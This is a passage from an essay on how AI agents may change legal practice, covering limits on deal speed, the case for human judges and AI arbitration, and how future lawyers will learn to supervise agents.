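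The time people need to read, think and decide can severely limit how much agents speed up a deal. A merger agreement of 88 single-spaced pages has about 44,000 words, which takes about three hours to read once at 240 words a minute. Negotiating it takes far longer. If reading, thinking and deciding take a fifth of the time a deal needs, the deal could go at most five times faster even if agents did everything else instantly.

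People could get around the limit by reading less, and many Americans already accept privacy policies unread. Curl and colleagues think customers do this because they can't change the terms or don't find reading worthwhile, so the habit doesn't show a general willingness to sign contracts they don't understand. The researchers acknowledge that their view of human involvement is "a normative position and not an empirical claim."

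As agents improve, clients will have more reason to think that reading contracts themselves isn't worthwhile. A finance director who has checked a hundred summaries and found them accurate will be tempted to sign the next contract on the summary alone, particularly if a competitor closes its deals in a day. Directors already rely on lawyers' summaries of long agreements. If they come to trust an agent's summaries as much, the time it takes a client to read a contract will limit the speed of deals only for clients who choose to read it. Curl and colleagues expect in-house lawyers to spend more time working out what contracts mean for the business. That seems plausible for a company's ten most important contracts, but less so for its other thousand.

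Their case for human judges is stronger. They argue that the US Constitution probably requires human judges in federal courts and that AI can invent facts or be open to private influence. They also raise moral objections. A person who loses their liberty or their children has reason to want a decision from someone who can understand what that loss means. Daniel and Richard Susskind also ask whether machines should do everything they are able to do. They contrast existing systems, which assist with parole, and a machine that would pass life sentences.

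A rule that a human must decide is harder to justify in routine cases such as debt claims, because it does little for a debtor if the human barely looks at the file. Human decisions in these cases can already be cursory. Some American state courts have dealt with the large number of debt claims by passing cases to assistants or running what Curl and colleagues call "judgeless courtrooms". The hurried checks of default judgments in Los Angeles are another example.

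Richard Susskind would rather ask whether governments or markets will offer AI alternatives to the courts that are faster, cheaper and more trusted, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Systems vs. Mindsets*. Arbitration, in which parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute, is an obvious place to try. Scholars disagree about whether American law allows it, and one argues that the governing statute rules out a machine arbitrator because it uses human pronouns. Curl and colleagues see advantages in a voluntary AI track, which would let researchers compare human and machine decisions. But companies often impose arbitration through contracts that customers can't negotiate, so customers would need a real choice about whether to use the AI track.

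Keeping human judges doesn't guarantee work for human advocates. A judge could read arguments written by two agents, or question the agents directly, and still decide the case alone. If courts should be human because a person should make the decision, that is a much stronger reason to keep human judges than to keep human advocates.

### Where future supervisors will learn

If people keep the final say, some of them must know enough to disagree with an agent. Lawyers have traditionally gained that knowledge by doing work that agents now do. In *AI is Removing the Work that Taught Lawyers how to Become Lawyers*, Ng (2026) writes that research taught juniors to tell a useful authority from one that only looked relevant, and that drafting made them decide how to structure an argument. When a senior lawyer returned a draft covered in comments, the junior learned that the obvious answer was often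 wrong. Ng, a partner at the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, calls these "small learning moments" and thinks juniors went through thousands of them.

Juniors did more than documents, though. Remus and Levy's invoices from the largest firms show how lawyers at different stages billed their time:

| Work | First two years | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Fact investigation | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| Advising clients | 8.3% | 14.8% |
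| Other communications | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Court appearances and preparation | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Negotiation | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| All five together | 45.6% | 44.6% |
| Document review, due diligence, research, drafting and writing | 26.6% | 18.2% |

The juniors and the partners billed about the same share of their time to work that involves other people. Agents would therefore remove much of the old apprenticeship, but not all of it. The figures probably understate the document work, since preparing for court also involves documents and some firms bill research under other headings because clients dislike paying for it.

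Paying for training is the more immediate problem. Clients used to pay for it as part of the bill, often unwillingly. In a 2011 report cited by Remus and Levy, a fifth of corporate legal departments refused to have first- or second-year lawyers on their matters. Clients have even less reason to accept a junior's draft at $600 an hour when an agent can produce one for $10. At $600 an hour, the 400 hours that Ropes & Gray is giving its juniors to learn AI would be worth $240,000 per junior if the firm could otherwise have sold them. A firm that pays for this may lose its best people to one that hires only experienced partners. Every firm would benefit from a supply of good supervisors, but each can save money by leaving others to train them.

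Law schools have started with courses on AI. Oliver Roberts, who teaches AI to lawyers and runs a company in the field, writes in Bloomberg Government's *Law Schools Must Move Faster on Teaching AI in Legal Practice* (2026) that Case Western Reserve's law school was the first in the United States to require one, followed by Mississippi College's. He wants students to use the tools and encounter invented cases and overconfident answers before they enter practice. He thinks students can quickly learn to write instructions for AI, but that understanding the task and verifying the result matter more. A short course can teach a student that an agent may omit a controlling case, but it can't by itself give the student enough knowledge of the field to notice which one.

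Furlong proposes changing how lawyers qualify. Regulators would license people who had proved that they could advocate for, advise and accompany clients. The ABA Journal reports that in his 2026 speech he called for a route into the profession based on "proven competence." That would test the abilities he expects to last, but someone would still have to give candidates practice in them.

AI could provide some of this practice. Yang and Nyarko mention tools that let people rehearse difficult negotiations with a simulated opponent. Schools could adapt the simulated clients that Zhang and colleagues built to test models. A student could spend an afternoon getting the facts from a reluctant client, then compare the resulting memo with the experts' list of points. A firm could give juniors agent reports with planted omissions and tell them within the hour what they had missed. Under traditional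 training, an associate might have waited days for comments on a draft and years to learn whether a clause worked.

There is little evidence that such training works. In the reasoning trial at Minnesota, early use of AI didn't harm students' later work, but the trial lasted only a few hours. Simulations also leave out the pressure of real consequences and the gradual learning that comes from seeing a deal go wrong. Nobody yet knows whether a lawyer trained mainly by correcting agents will notice what an agent has left out.

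Clark doubts that checking will remain possible, because better systems will also be harder to understand. That would make training supervisors pointless in the long run, although lawyers could still check quotations against their sources. Firms have to decide whether to keep training juniors before this is settled, because a junior hired in 2028 is unlikely to be ready to supervise a large merger before the mid-2030s. Firms that keep training will have wasted some money if agents no longer need supervisors by then, but a profession that stopped training in 2028 and still needed supervisors would take years to train them.
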